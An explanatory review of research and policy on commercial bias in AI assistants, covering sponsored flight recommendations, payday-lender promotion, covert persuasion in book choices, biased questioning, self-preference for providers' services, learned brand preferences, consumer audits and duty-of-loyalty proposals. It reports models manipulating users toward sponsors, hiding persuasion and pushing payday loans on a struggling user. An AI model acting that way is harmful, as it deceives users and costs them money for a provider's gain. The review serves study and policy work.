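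The reproduction also confirmed that the size of the commission has little effect on the rate of sponsored recommendations. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify the replies. Both teams used another language model as a judge, because sorting thousands of replies by hand would take too long. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsor, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini counted 71%. An early version of the reproduction gave a rate of only 4.7%, because the judge reached its output limit while reasoning, before giving a verdict. Differences of a few points between the tested models therefore mean little, but any judge would show a difference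 between a model that recommends the sponsor in nearly every trial and one that hardly ever does.

### What a short request from the user can do

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users can protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. They tried four requests, one per message, each no longer than 30 tokens (the word-like pieces of text that models process).

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
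|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most effective request was to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which left only one sensible choice because the two flights had comparable schedules. Choosing the cheapest would be a poor way to buy a rice cooker, because it might burn the rice. The request to disregard sponsors is a fairer test because it doesn't mention price, and it still worked very well.

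Asking for a neutral table may work less well in practice. The experiment gave the model both flights, but a real assistant searches for offers itself and could leave the cheaper one out of the table. A company that wanted to favour sponsors could also write firmer instructions than the mild ones in the test. And the user has to suspect a problem before she thinks to ask for a table.

Companies can try to fix the problem through the system prompt, with mixed results. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table brought it to zero. In the original study, the same kind of instruction usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend sponsors more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. Nobody has explained this increase. A travel site with good intentions therefore has to test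 its instructions rather than assume they work.

The most harmful case in either study was separate from the four requests. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. In the original study, the instruction applied only when a loan was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of trials, but every other model did so in at least 60%. In the reproduction, the downloadable models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

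The reproduction counted every reply that named a lender or a payday loan, including replies that warned against them. Maier and colleagues estimate from a sample of 30 replies that this inflates the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few for such a precise estimate, but the true rate would still be very high even if the error were several times larger.

Maier and colleagues tested the user requests only on flights. A comparison table seems unlikely to help with payday loans, since it might show the least expensive loan to someone who should be talking to a debt adviser. They conclude that safety training is the only remaining control. Claude's result shows that a model can decline to promote a harmful product under the same instructions, though the law could also forbid companies to give such instructions.

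### Persuasion in conversation

The flight tests measured what models recommend, but people can ignore a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive it. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

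Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Promoted books correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
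| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give about 20%. Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came only when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. All five models were about equally effective.

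The result for labels is the most worrying, because labelling is the usual remedy for advertising. The warning and labels together reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, too little to rule out chance. A label shows readers that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot has also described the other books less enthusiastically for the same reason.

Lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives seem to have mattered more than praise for the sponsored books. The persuading models used glowing language for nearly all sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when the model added doubts and warnings about the alternatives, or described them briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, because the models decided how to talk to each person and may have adjusted to people who were already easy to persuade. Still, it suggests that auditors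 should read what an assistant writes about the products it doesn't recommend. The models rarely invented facts, so fact-checking would miss most of the persuasion.

The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. The sponsored titles were a random selection from a catalogue based on readers' lists of the best books of the last two decades. In all five groups, a similar share of participants (30% to 39%) kept their book when offered a dollar instead. After participants learned which books the system had promoted, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most of those who had wanted their book still did.

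Choosing a free e-book is also a low-stakes decision. People may resist persuasion more when they spend $1,000 of their own money on a laptop, but they would also lose more if it worked. A real advertiser might get a stronger effect by choosing whom to persuade instead of promoting books at random.

### Steering through questions

An assistant can influence a decision before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, scored out of ten.

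| | Feature this buyer cares about most | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The assistant asks a user whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers comfort, and a recommender given only this answer picks B. A would benefit her more, scoring 0.76 on Li's scale against about 0.53 for B, but the assistant never asked about the feature on which A is better.

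Another buyer, who cares most about comfort, would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, but for him B is the best choice. Someone reading both conversations could not tell which buyer the assistant had served badly, because every statement in them is true and the recommendation follows from the answer.

Li tested this in September 2026 with simulated buyers. One language model asked the question, and a second program chose the product without knowing which one had a sponsor. With neutral questions, the second program chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling the questioner to stay helpful but that the platform would profit from a sale made no difference. When the questioner was instructed to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 simulated buyers did worse than with neutral questions, and none did better.

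A mild incentive had no effect in Li's test, while a mild instruction changed many of the flight recommendations. But Li used a newer model and only 20 combinations of products and buyers, all built from the same template. The test shows that biased questions can steer a choice, but it can't show whether any company uses them or how real shoppers would respond. A shopper who cares about sound, for example, might say so.

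Li's results also suggest that auditors should check which questions an assistant didn't ask. A judge model read 20 of the conversations with biased questions and found every recommendation consistent with the buyer's answer, including five that left the buyer clearly worse off. When the judge assessed whether the question covered the real trade-off between the products, it marked all 20 as failures.

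### Favouring the provider's own services

A provider can also gain without a sponsor if its assistant picks the provider's own services. This is easiest to measure in programming, where the finished code shows whose service the model chose. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a test made up of 20 tasks that several cloud companies' services can handle, such as storing files or converting speech to text. Ten of the tested models came from companies that own or are closely tied to such services: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, and OpenAI through its partnership with Microsoft. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as independent controls.

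A model might choose Google's service because it is popular or suits the task. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate at which the independent models chose it from the rate at which Google's own model did. They call the difference vertical integration bias, meaning the extra preference for the company's own service.

When writing a single piece of code, six of the ten models showed a significant bias towards their own company's services, up to 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they worked as agents, using tools to build a ten-file project, the bias grew for most of them.

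| Model | Bias when writing one piece of code | Bias when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 points | 39.2 points |
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 12.2 points | 30.8 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 points | 18.2 points |

Early choices also carried over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Some of this consistency is reasonable, because developers often prefer one supplier to several. But the independent models were less consistent. In comparable projects, four of the five models that the researchers could compare with them stuck with their own company's services 30 to 47 percentage points more often.

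This bias matters more when an agent does the work, because the developer may not read every file. She could find out months later that her project depends on Google throughout and would be expensive to move. Listing the alternatives in the request did not reliably remove the bias. Catal and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen services were worse or more expensive, so their figures show a risk of dependence rather than an actual loss.

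A model may also favour its maker because of the name in its instructions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match each word in a list of good and bad words with one of two AI systems. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the good words with their own names and the bad words with a rival's in 87–98% of cases.

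The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, probably because the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT and the interface does not include that line. When they added such a line, the preference came back. When the line identified the model as Gemini or Claude instead, GPT-4o favoured that rival almost every time. The name also affected which company it favoured. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of cases when its instructions called it ChatGPT, and in 10% when they called it Gemini.

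The same thing happened in more practical decisions, but the effects were much smaller. The models rated job candidates who had praised one of two AI systems, as well as security software and medical chatbots that ran on one of the two. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave higher marks to the option associated with the name in their instructions. The gap was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which would change the choice only when the options were otherwise close. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the gap.

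Every provider has an innocent reason to tell its assistant its name. If these results hold for newer models, that instruction alone could bias some of the assistant's advice, even if nobody intended it. The name might even matter more than who trained the model. For example, Siri AI runs on models based on Gemini, but it might favour Apple over Google if its instructions call it Siri, though none of these studies tested that.

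### Preferences learned in training

In the experiments with sponsors and biased questions, the favouring was intended, because the researchers wrote the instructions that caused it. In the coding experiments, nobody asked the models to choose Google or Amazon, and Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. They did not test any causes, but a Google model may choose Google's services because its training included more examples of them.

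Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, traced some learned preferences to a stage of training. He asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand models picked most often was different from the one they named most often. Models named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks, and named Chrome for browsers but picked Firefox.

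He compared versions of three groups of open models from successive stages of training. The clearest change came in preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it towards the answer marked as better. This made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the commonly picked brand.

The training examples contained almost no brand recommendations. Among 260,000 pairs used for one group, the better answer named the commonly picked brand only three times. Training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model went from picking pesto 5% of the time to 67% over this and an earlier stage of training. Parikh suspects that the models learned general preferences from whoever judged the answers. In one case the judge was GPT-4o, and training moved the new model's picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourites. A model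 can apparently acquire preferences from another company's model without any payment.

Learned preferences don't always favour the company that trained the model. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Google's models favoured Google's services when writing code but not when advising consumers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a result for one kind of advice can't be assumed to hold for another.

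Some preferences follow nationality more than ownership. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and China's DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions about topics such as hotels, electric cars and weekend trips. They wrote the questions to imitate different kinds of customer, such as bargain hunters and people concerned about the environment. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places for every kind of customer, while DeepSeek was more balanced.

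These results don't show that the advice is bad. Brooks may well be a better choice than Nike for many runners, and neither study measured whether people were happier with the recommended brand. In the rice cooker example, a learned preference adds points to B regardless of c. If those points put B ahead of A, the user loses 8, just as she would if the seller had paid, but she loses nothing if B was the better cooker anyway.

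Intent matters more when deciding what to do. A company can quickly delete an instruction to favour sponsors, but it may have to retrain a model to remove a preference the model learned by accident. Once the company has measured such a preference and knows it profits from it, keeping the preference is also a choice.

### Audits of the assistants consumers use

In most of these experiments, researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces and wrote the system prompts themselves. But when people ask ChatGPT what to buy, OpenAI chooses the model, writes the system prompt and provides the web search. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the versions that consumers see (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They took 117 real shopping questions from public collections of chatbot conversations and asked each one three times on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's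 AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. They ran the audit from the Netherlands without logging in.

ChatGPT gave the firmest advice. It expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. This confidence might make people more likely to follow the advice, but the audit did not measure what anyone bought.

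ChatGPT was also the least consistent. When the researchers asked it the same question twice, only 18% of all the products in the two answers appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. All three figures are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

Favouritism is hard to detect from a single answer, because an assistant could easily recommend a sponsor's phone, or leave it out, by chance. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group to detect a difference of about ten points. An auditor looking for a bias of that size would need a similar number of answers, and would have to collect them before the company changed its model.

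Testing through the programming interface would be quicker, but it gives different results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the interface as soon as they had captured the consumer version's answer. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in ChatGPT's two answers appeared in both. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same model, so they can't say what caused the gap. Given this gap and the disappearance of GPT-4o's preference for itself, rates from the laboratory studies should not be read as rates for the products people use.

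The audit did not test whether the assistants favoured advertisers or their own makers. That would require knowing who had paid, or finding questions where the maker's product competes with a clearly better one. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon was easier because Amazon showed a ranked list with a price beside each offer, so software could check whether the cheapest came first. Researchers have much less to check when a chatbot names one phone and explains why.

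Access to a company's instructions and records would help more than collecting more of its assistant's answers. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the European Commission decided at the end of August 2026 to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. OpenAI therefore has to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. If that access includes system prompts, auditors could check them directly for an instruction to favour sponsors. They would still need experiments to find preferences that nobody wrote down.

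### Comparing built-in assistants with user-chosen agents

None of the experiments and audits described here compares whom a built-in assistant and a user-chosen agent favour when given the same tasks. The travel site supplied the booking assistant in the flight tests, so it was in effect built in, but no outside agent searched the same flights for the same user. The September audit put the same questions to ChatGPT and to AI Overviews, which is built into Google Search, but it compared their style, consistency and sources.

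VIBench comes closer, because models with and without a company interest did the same work. But they all ran in the same independent coding tool, so the test isolates the effect of who made the model and does not measure the effect of building an assistant into a platform.

Li cites a 2026 experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied whom a shopping agent worked for. According to the paper's title, the assigned role "induces sponsorship bias". The difference between the roles is close to that between an assistant that serves a shop and one that serves a shopper, although a role in a prompt is much easier to change than a company's business. Researchers have also begun to build tests, such as *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), for agents that belong to users and work through platforms.

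A direct comparison would give Gemini and ChatGPT the same shopping tasks on the same Android phone, with products whose price and quality the researchers already knew. Today the result would be hard to interpret. If ChatGPT bought the worse rice cooker, Android might have kept ChatGPT out of the app that sold the better one. This should be less of a problem once Google opens Android's functions to rivals in the EU, which it must do by August 2027.

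## Proposals for agents that owe loyalty to the user

A human buying agent who secretly took money from a seller would breach the duty of loyalty. An AI assistant can do much the same on its provider's instructions, and the provider probably doesn't owe the user that duty. Some proposals would give people assistants that no platform controls, while others would impose that duty on every provider, including the platforms.

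### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues want assistants outside the platforms' control. They ask whether an intermediary is a representative or a go-between, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the two sides can do. A neutral intermediary passes along whatever it receives, while eBay shapes the dealings between buyers and sellers, for example by stopping them from swapping contact details.

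These three dimensions don't always go together, since a lawyer who represents only one client can still cheat him. According to the paper, today's platforms mediate between two sides, serve their own interests and set the rules. A "platform agent" would do the same with far more knowledge of its user. An "agent advocate" would represent the user alone and act only in his interests. It would run on his own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Most real assistants would fall between the two. The contrast is weakest on the third dimension, because an advocate that searches the web for the user also decides what he sees.

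Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to prevail by default. The big platforms have users, data on how people work, and billions of dollars in AI investment to recoup. They can also buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Newer companies such as OpenAI have little reason to behave differently, because they can hope to become platforms themselves. OpenAI began testing advertisements the year after the paper came out, which fits the prediction.

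The paper proposes three remedies. The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. A small developer that builds on a platform's model can lose access if the platform changes strategy, and the licence may forbid products that take revenue from the platform. The second is open standards, including credentials that show who is responsible for an agent and clearing houses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. The third is market regulation that stops platforms from blocking agents, as the EU is attempting to do on Android.

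All this would make an agent advocate easier to build but would do little to keep one loyal. The credentials would help most with loyalty. They could certify that an agent is bound by a fiduciary duty, the kind a lawyer owes a client, though someone would still have to define what that duty requires.

### What a human agent owes

In agency law, an agent agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an agent whose principal asks him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000. He may not bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she would pay no more than she expected. The duty of loyalty gives her the benefit of everything he does for her, so she doesn't have to list every way he might cheat her.

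They then imagine an AI agent that has to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never hear of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach his duty.

The company can arrange this through the system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. This kind of ranking has good uses, such as preventing users from switching off safety rules, but it also allows a hidden instruction to favor one seller to override a user's request for the best price.

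AI developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that the $450 purchase could pass as helpful and do no apparent harm, so they want models to be trained for loyalty too. They hope companies will do this voluntarily, since good practice can protect a company in court. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on measures that included catching counterfeits, and this helped it defeat a lawsuit from Tiffany. But Tiffany knew about the counterfeits and could afford lawyers, so its case gives companies little reason to fear a lawsuit from the woman who overpaid by $25.

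Existing law probably does little to make an AI assistant loyal to its user. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the assistant can't owe that person a duty. Courts are also unlikely to treat the assistant's provider as the user's agent, because the user doesn't directly control what the provider does. Agency law shows what a duty of loyalty could look like, but legislators or regulators would have to create it.

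### From AI loyalty to draft laws

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) proposed loyal AI systems when Siri and Alexa mostly played music and set reminders. It calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first. It says designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and visibly disclose any that remain.

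This went further than an earlier proposal to treat large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties towards the people whose data they hold. Critics complained that that proposal left targeted advertising in place. Aguirre and colleagues accept that loyal AI would require a different way of making money.

Later work relies on the comparison with professionals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) starts with the example of a patient who has to trust a doctor's knowledge and is therefore easy to exploit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer and applies it both to sales and to features that keep people using an assistant. It objects to commercial choices that "primarily subordinate user welfare", but the word "primarily" could exempt many choices that still subordinate user welfare to some degree.

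Stanford University and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, have been trying to make agents' loyalty measurable. Their work began with a workshop in April 2025, described in Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa took part in a later workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the resulting project's plans for a neutral rating service for agents, a way to move an assistant's memory between providers, and a way for users to grant and revoke an agent's authority.

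US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would give users the right to send agents into large online platforms, and would bind those agents to what Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls a "duty of loyalty". Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules from the register.

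A 2025 North Carolina bill, S 624, is mainly about chatbots that people confide in. According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*, it would forbid platforms to design these chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests, and it covers emotional dependence. ITIF (2025) considers the bill too sweeping and prefers narrower rules, such as clear disclosures. The term "best interests" is vague, since it is hard to say whether a user who enjoys talking to a chatbot for an hour every evening is acting against their own best interests.

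Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated in May 2026, lists many state bills but only one, S 624, under a duty of loyalty. S 624 had not passed by then, and neither it nor the AI AGENT Act appears to have become law as of early December.

### Disclose the conflict, ask about it or forbid it

A duty of loyalty can mean several things in practice. The table shows how different rules would apply to the item that cost $450 from one seller and $425 from another.

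| Rule | What the provider has to do | Is the $450 purchase allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the user about its deal with the seller | Yes, once it has told her |
| Consent | Get her agreement to the conflict | Yes, if she agreed |
| Ban on gaining at the user's expense | Make sure the deal doesn't leave her worse off | No, because she lost $25 |
| Ban on gaining from sellers at all | Refuse the payment or pass it on to her | No, and it could not keep a commission on the $425 offer either |

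Disclosure is the mildest rule and the least likely to work. Aguirre and colleagues predicted that companies would bury their declarations in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many that people would dismiss them like privacy notices. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. Users may not even see the options their agent rejected. The book experiment also suggests that disclosure has little effect, since "Sponsored" labels made little difference there.

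Consent requires more of the provider. Agency law generally lets a principal agree to a conflict after the agent has explained it fully. Many American states let a real estate agent represent both buyer and seller if both agree, although The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* says an agent cannot do this. A home buyer may well read the form and ask questions, but someone setting up a phone will probably tap "Agree", especially if the assistant won't work otherwise.

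The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) doesn't let users waive the duties it imposes, whether by contract or "any form of user consent". It forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This wording is clumsy because the agent is software and has nothing to gain. The draft's separate bans on foreseeable harm and on ignoring the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover cases where the provider benefits instead.

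The draft is less strict than the widget example, where the agent may not keep the $1,000 even if his principal is content to pay $10,000. Under a test of detriment to the user, a provider could take a commission whenever the paying seller also had the best offer. Commissions could then fund some free assistants, but an investigator would have to judge whether each purchase was a good one, which is easy when two shops sell the same item and much harder when the customer is choosing between two different rice cookers.

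A ban on keeping commissions would be simpler to enforce, because the FTC could look for them in the provider's contracts and accounts. An assistant could still accept a commission and credit it to the user, as a human agent would have to. But the ban wouldn't stop Google from favouring its own services, since no outside seller pays for that.

The Stanford brief sensibly combines the rules. Providers would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer people towards their own or their partners' products in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests. They would need users' consent before using data from a task for anything else, such as advertising, and before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. This is cautious, but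 it would leave out most of the shopping and travel tasks on which researchers have measured favouritism.

### Independent providers need money too

Kapoor and colleagues concede that the maker of an agent advocate has the same incentives as any other company, and may later turn its product into a platform agent. They answer that their remedies would help, and that agents can get round the network effects that defeated earlier challenges to the platforms. This explains how an advocate could win users but gives little assurance that it would stay loyal. Zhang and colleagues, who also favour user-controlled agents, are more worried that the agent's supplier could become the next gatekeeper, because it sets the defaults and influences which services people find.

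Aguirre and colleagues argue that a provider's income should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. A subscription meets that test, and they suggest that a loyal Siri would too if Apple included its cost in the price of an iPhone. Apple would then have no reason to prefer one pizzeria to another, but it would still gain by keeping the user on an iPhone and buying through its App Store.

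Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that paid assistants raise a problem of fairness, because people with less money might have to settle for disloyal ones. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that non-profit agents could make loyalty their selling point, though they would need funding too. This unfairness is therefore a strong objection to relying on independence alone, but a much weaker one to a legal duty of loyalty, which would bind providers however they earned their money.

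### Proving that an assistant was disloyal

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty, since users can't see the steering and usually lose only small amounts. If an assistant cost a million people $25 each, they would lose $25 million in total, but hardly any of them would sue. The Senate draft leaves enforcement to the FTC and counts each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

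The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to users on request. Such a record would include the purchase at $450, but it might leave out the offer at $425, because ignoring an offer isn't obviously an action. The law could require a list of the offers the agent considered, but that list would still leave out any shop the agent never searched.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests whether an agent keeps to explicit contract terms, which avoids having to define someone's best interests. Such a test can cover only the situations its author thought of. An agent might also pass by declining requests that its terms allow, which would fail the user in a different way.

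Independent certification could help, but the Senate draft defines independence loosely. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. A body that got 45% of its income from Google and 45% from Amazon would pass this test. Its certificate would create a presumption that an agent was complying, which the FTC would have to rebut.

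Aguirre and colleagues suggest separating clear disloyalty, such as taking a kickback to recommend a worse option, from cases where the user's wishes were vague. This is the most convincing reply to the objection. A regulator can demand the system prompt and find out who paid for a recommendation, even though it may never be able to say which rice cooker was best for someone.

### Harm to other people

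An agent that is perfectly loyal to its user could harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised to spend the evening of his wedding anniversary with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

They reply that true loyalty includes loyalty to the user's own values, and that a decent person wouldn't want an assistant to do that. For users who aren't decent, they propose that assistants give other people's interests a minimum weight and follow some hard limits. They admit that bad actors would still use loyal assistants to do harm.

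Riedl and Desai would have an agent be loyal "except when the actions violate the law". This would still let an assistant harm others lawfully. For instance, it could book tables at four restaurants and cancel three of them at the last minute, which suits its user but costs the restaurants money. Riedl and Desai do want agents to disclose whom they represent, so that a restaurant can tell a returning customer's assistant from a bot that resells tables.

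Requiring agents to give other people's interests a minimum weight would handle the example of the four tables better than relying on the user's own values. But it conflicts with another of Riedl and Desai's examples, in which an agent buys a more expensive record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. They consider this disloyal if the agent's concern for animals comes from its training rather than from the user. Both positions are defensible if the limits that protect others are public and the same for every provider. A company's private view of which sellers deserve support should not cost the user money without her agreement.

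### People may prefer the assistant that came with the phone

Built-in assistants are convenient, and their makers have more data, computing power and engineers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that many people may prefer them, but argue that even some of the risks of platform agents would justify moving as far towards advocates as is feasible. That argument doesn't give a busy person a reason to install an advocate. Aguirre and colleagues are more realistic. They note that consumers have often chosen speed, ease of use and a low price over privacy and transparency, and they don't expect market pressure to be enough.

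If most people keep the built-in assistant, it makes sense to impose the duty of loyalty there too. It is unclear whether the AI AGENT Act would do so. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as assuming that consumers will get their agents from third parties. The June draft mentions "embedded agents" supplied by large platforms, but only to let the FTC write special terms for them. Agents must register to use the interfaces that platforms have to open to outside agents, and a platform's own assistant may not need those interfaces. Unless Congress closes this gap, the strictest duties could fall on the assistants that the fewest people use.

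### What technical safeguards can guarantee

Technology can make some kinds of disloyalty harder, though each safeguard leaves something out.

| Safeguard | What it can guarantee if it works | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A model that runs on the user's device | Private data stays there unless the agent sends it out | That the model has no learned preferences, or that outside services show it every offer |
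| Credentials for agents | A shop can check who runs the agent and what the user authorised | That the agent chose well |
| Outside audits | Someone other than the provider has examined the instructions, contracts or test results | That the next version, or any single choice, is loyal |
| Portable memory | The user can change assistants without starting again | That she will notice when she should |

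Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the work between the device and the cloud. An agent on the phone would interpret the request and send a service only the details it needs. The service would return several options with reasons, and the phone would check them against the user's private limits before choosing. Someone booking a flight could share her dates but not her budget, so the airline could not raise its price to match what she could pay. A purely local agent couldn't book the flight, because live prices and bookings are on other companies' servers. The phone still depends on those servers for its options, so it can't choose a cheap flight that the booking service doesn't send.

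Running the model locally also makes it harder for a company to secretly add new instructions, provided the user controls the updates. It does not remove preferences the model picked up in training. Auditors would have to test for those again after each significant change to the model or its system prompt.

Portable memory deals with the lock-in that worries Kapoor and colleagues most. After several years, an assistant may know a user's allergies, her shoe size and how she likes to word an email. A better assistant that knows none of this will seem worse for months. If teaching it would take $100 worth of her time, her current provider could steer her into almost $100 of bad purchases before switching was worth the trouble. If she could transfer the assistant's memory with $10 worth of effort, that limit would fall to about $10.

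The Stanford project's Human Context Protocol would connect assistants such as ChatGPT to a separate memory manager, so the user's memory would not have to belong to any one of them. The project has not yet shown that large providers will support the protocol, and they have an obvious reason not to. Moving a memory also gives another company a detailed profile of the user, so she would need control over which parts each assistant can read. She also has no reason to move her memory until someone tells her about the $425 offer.
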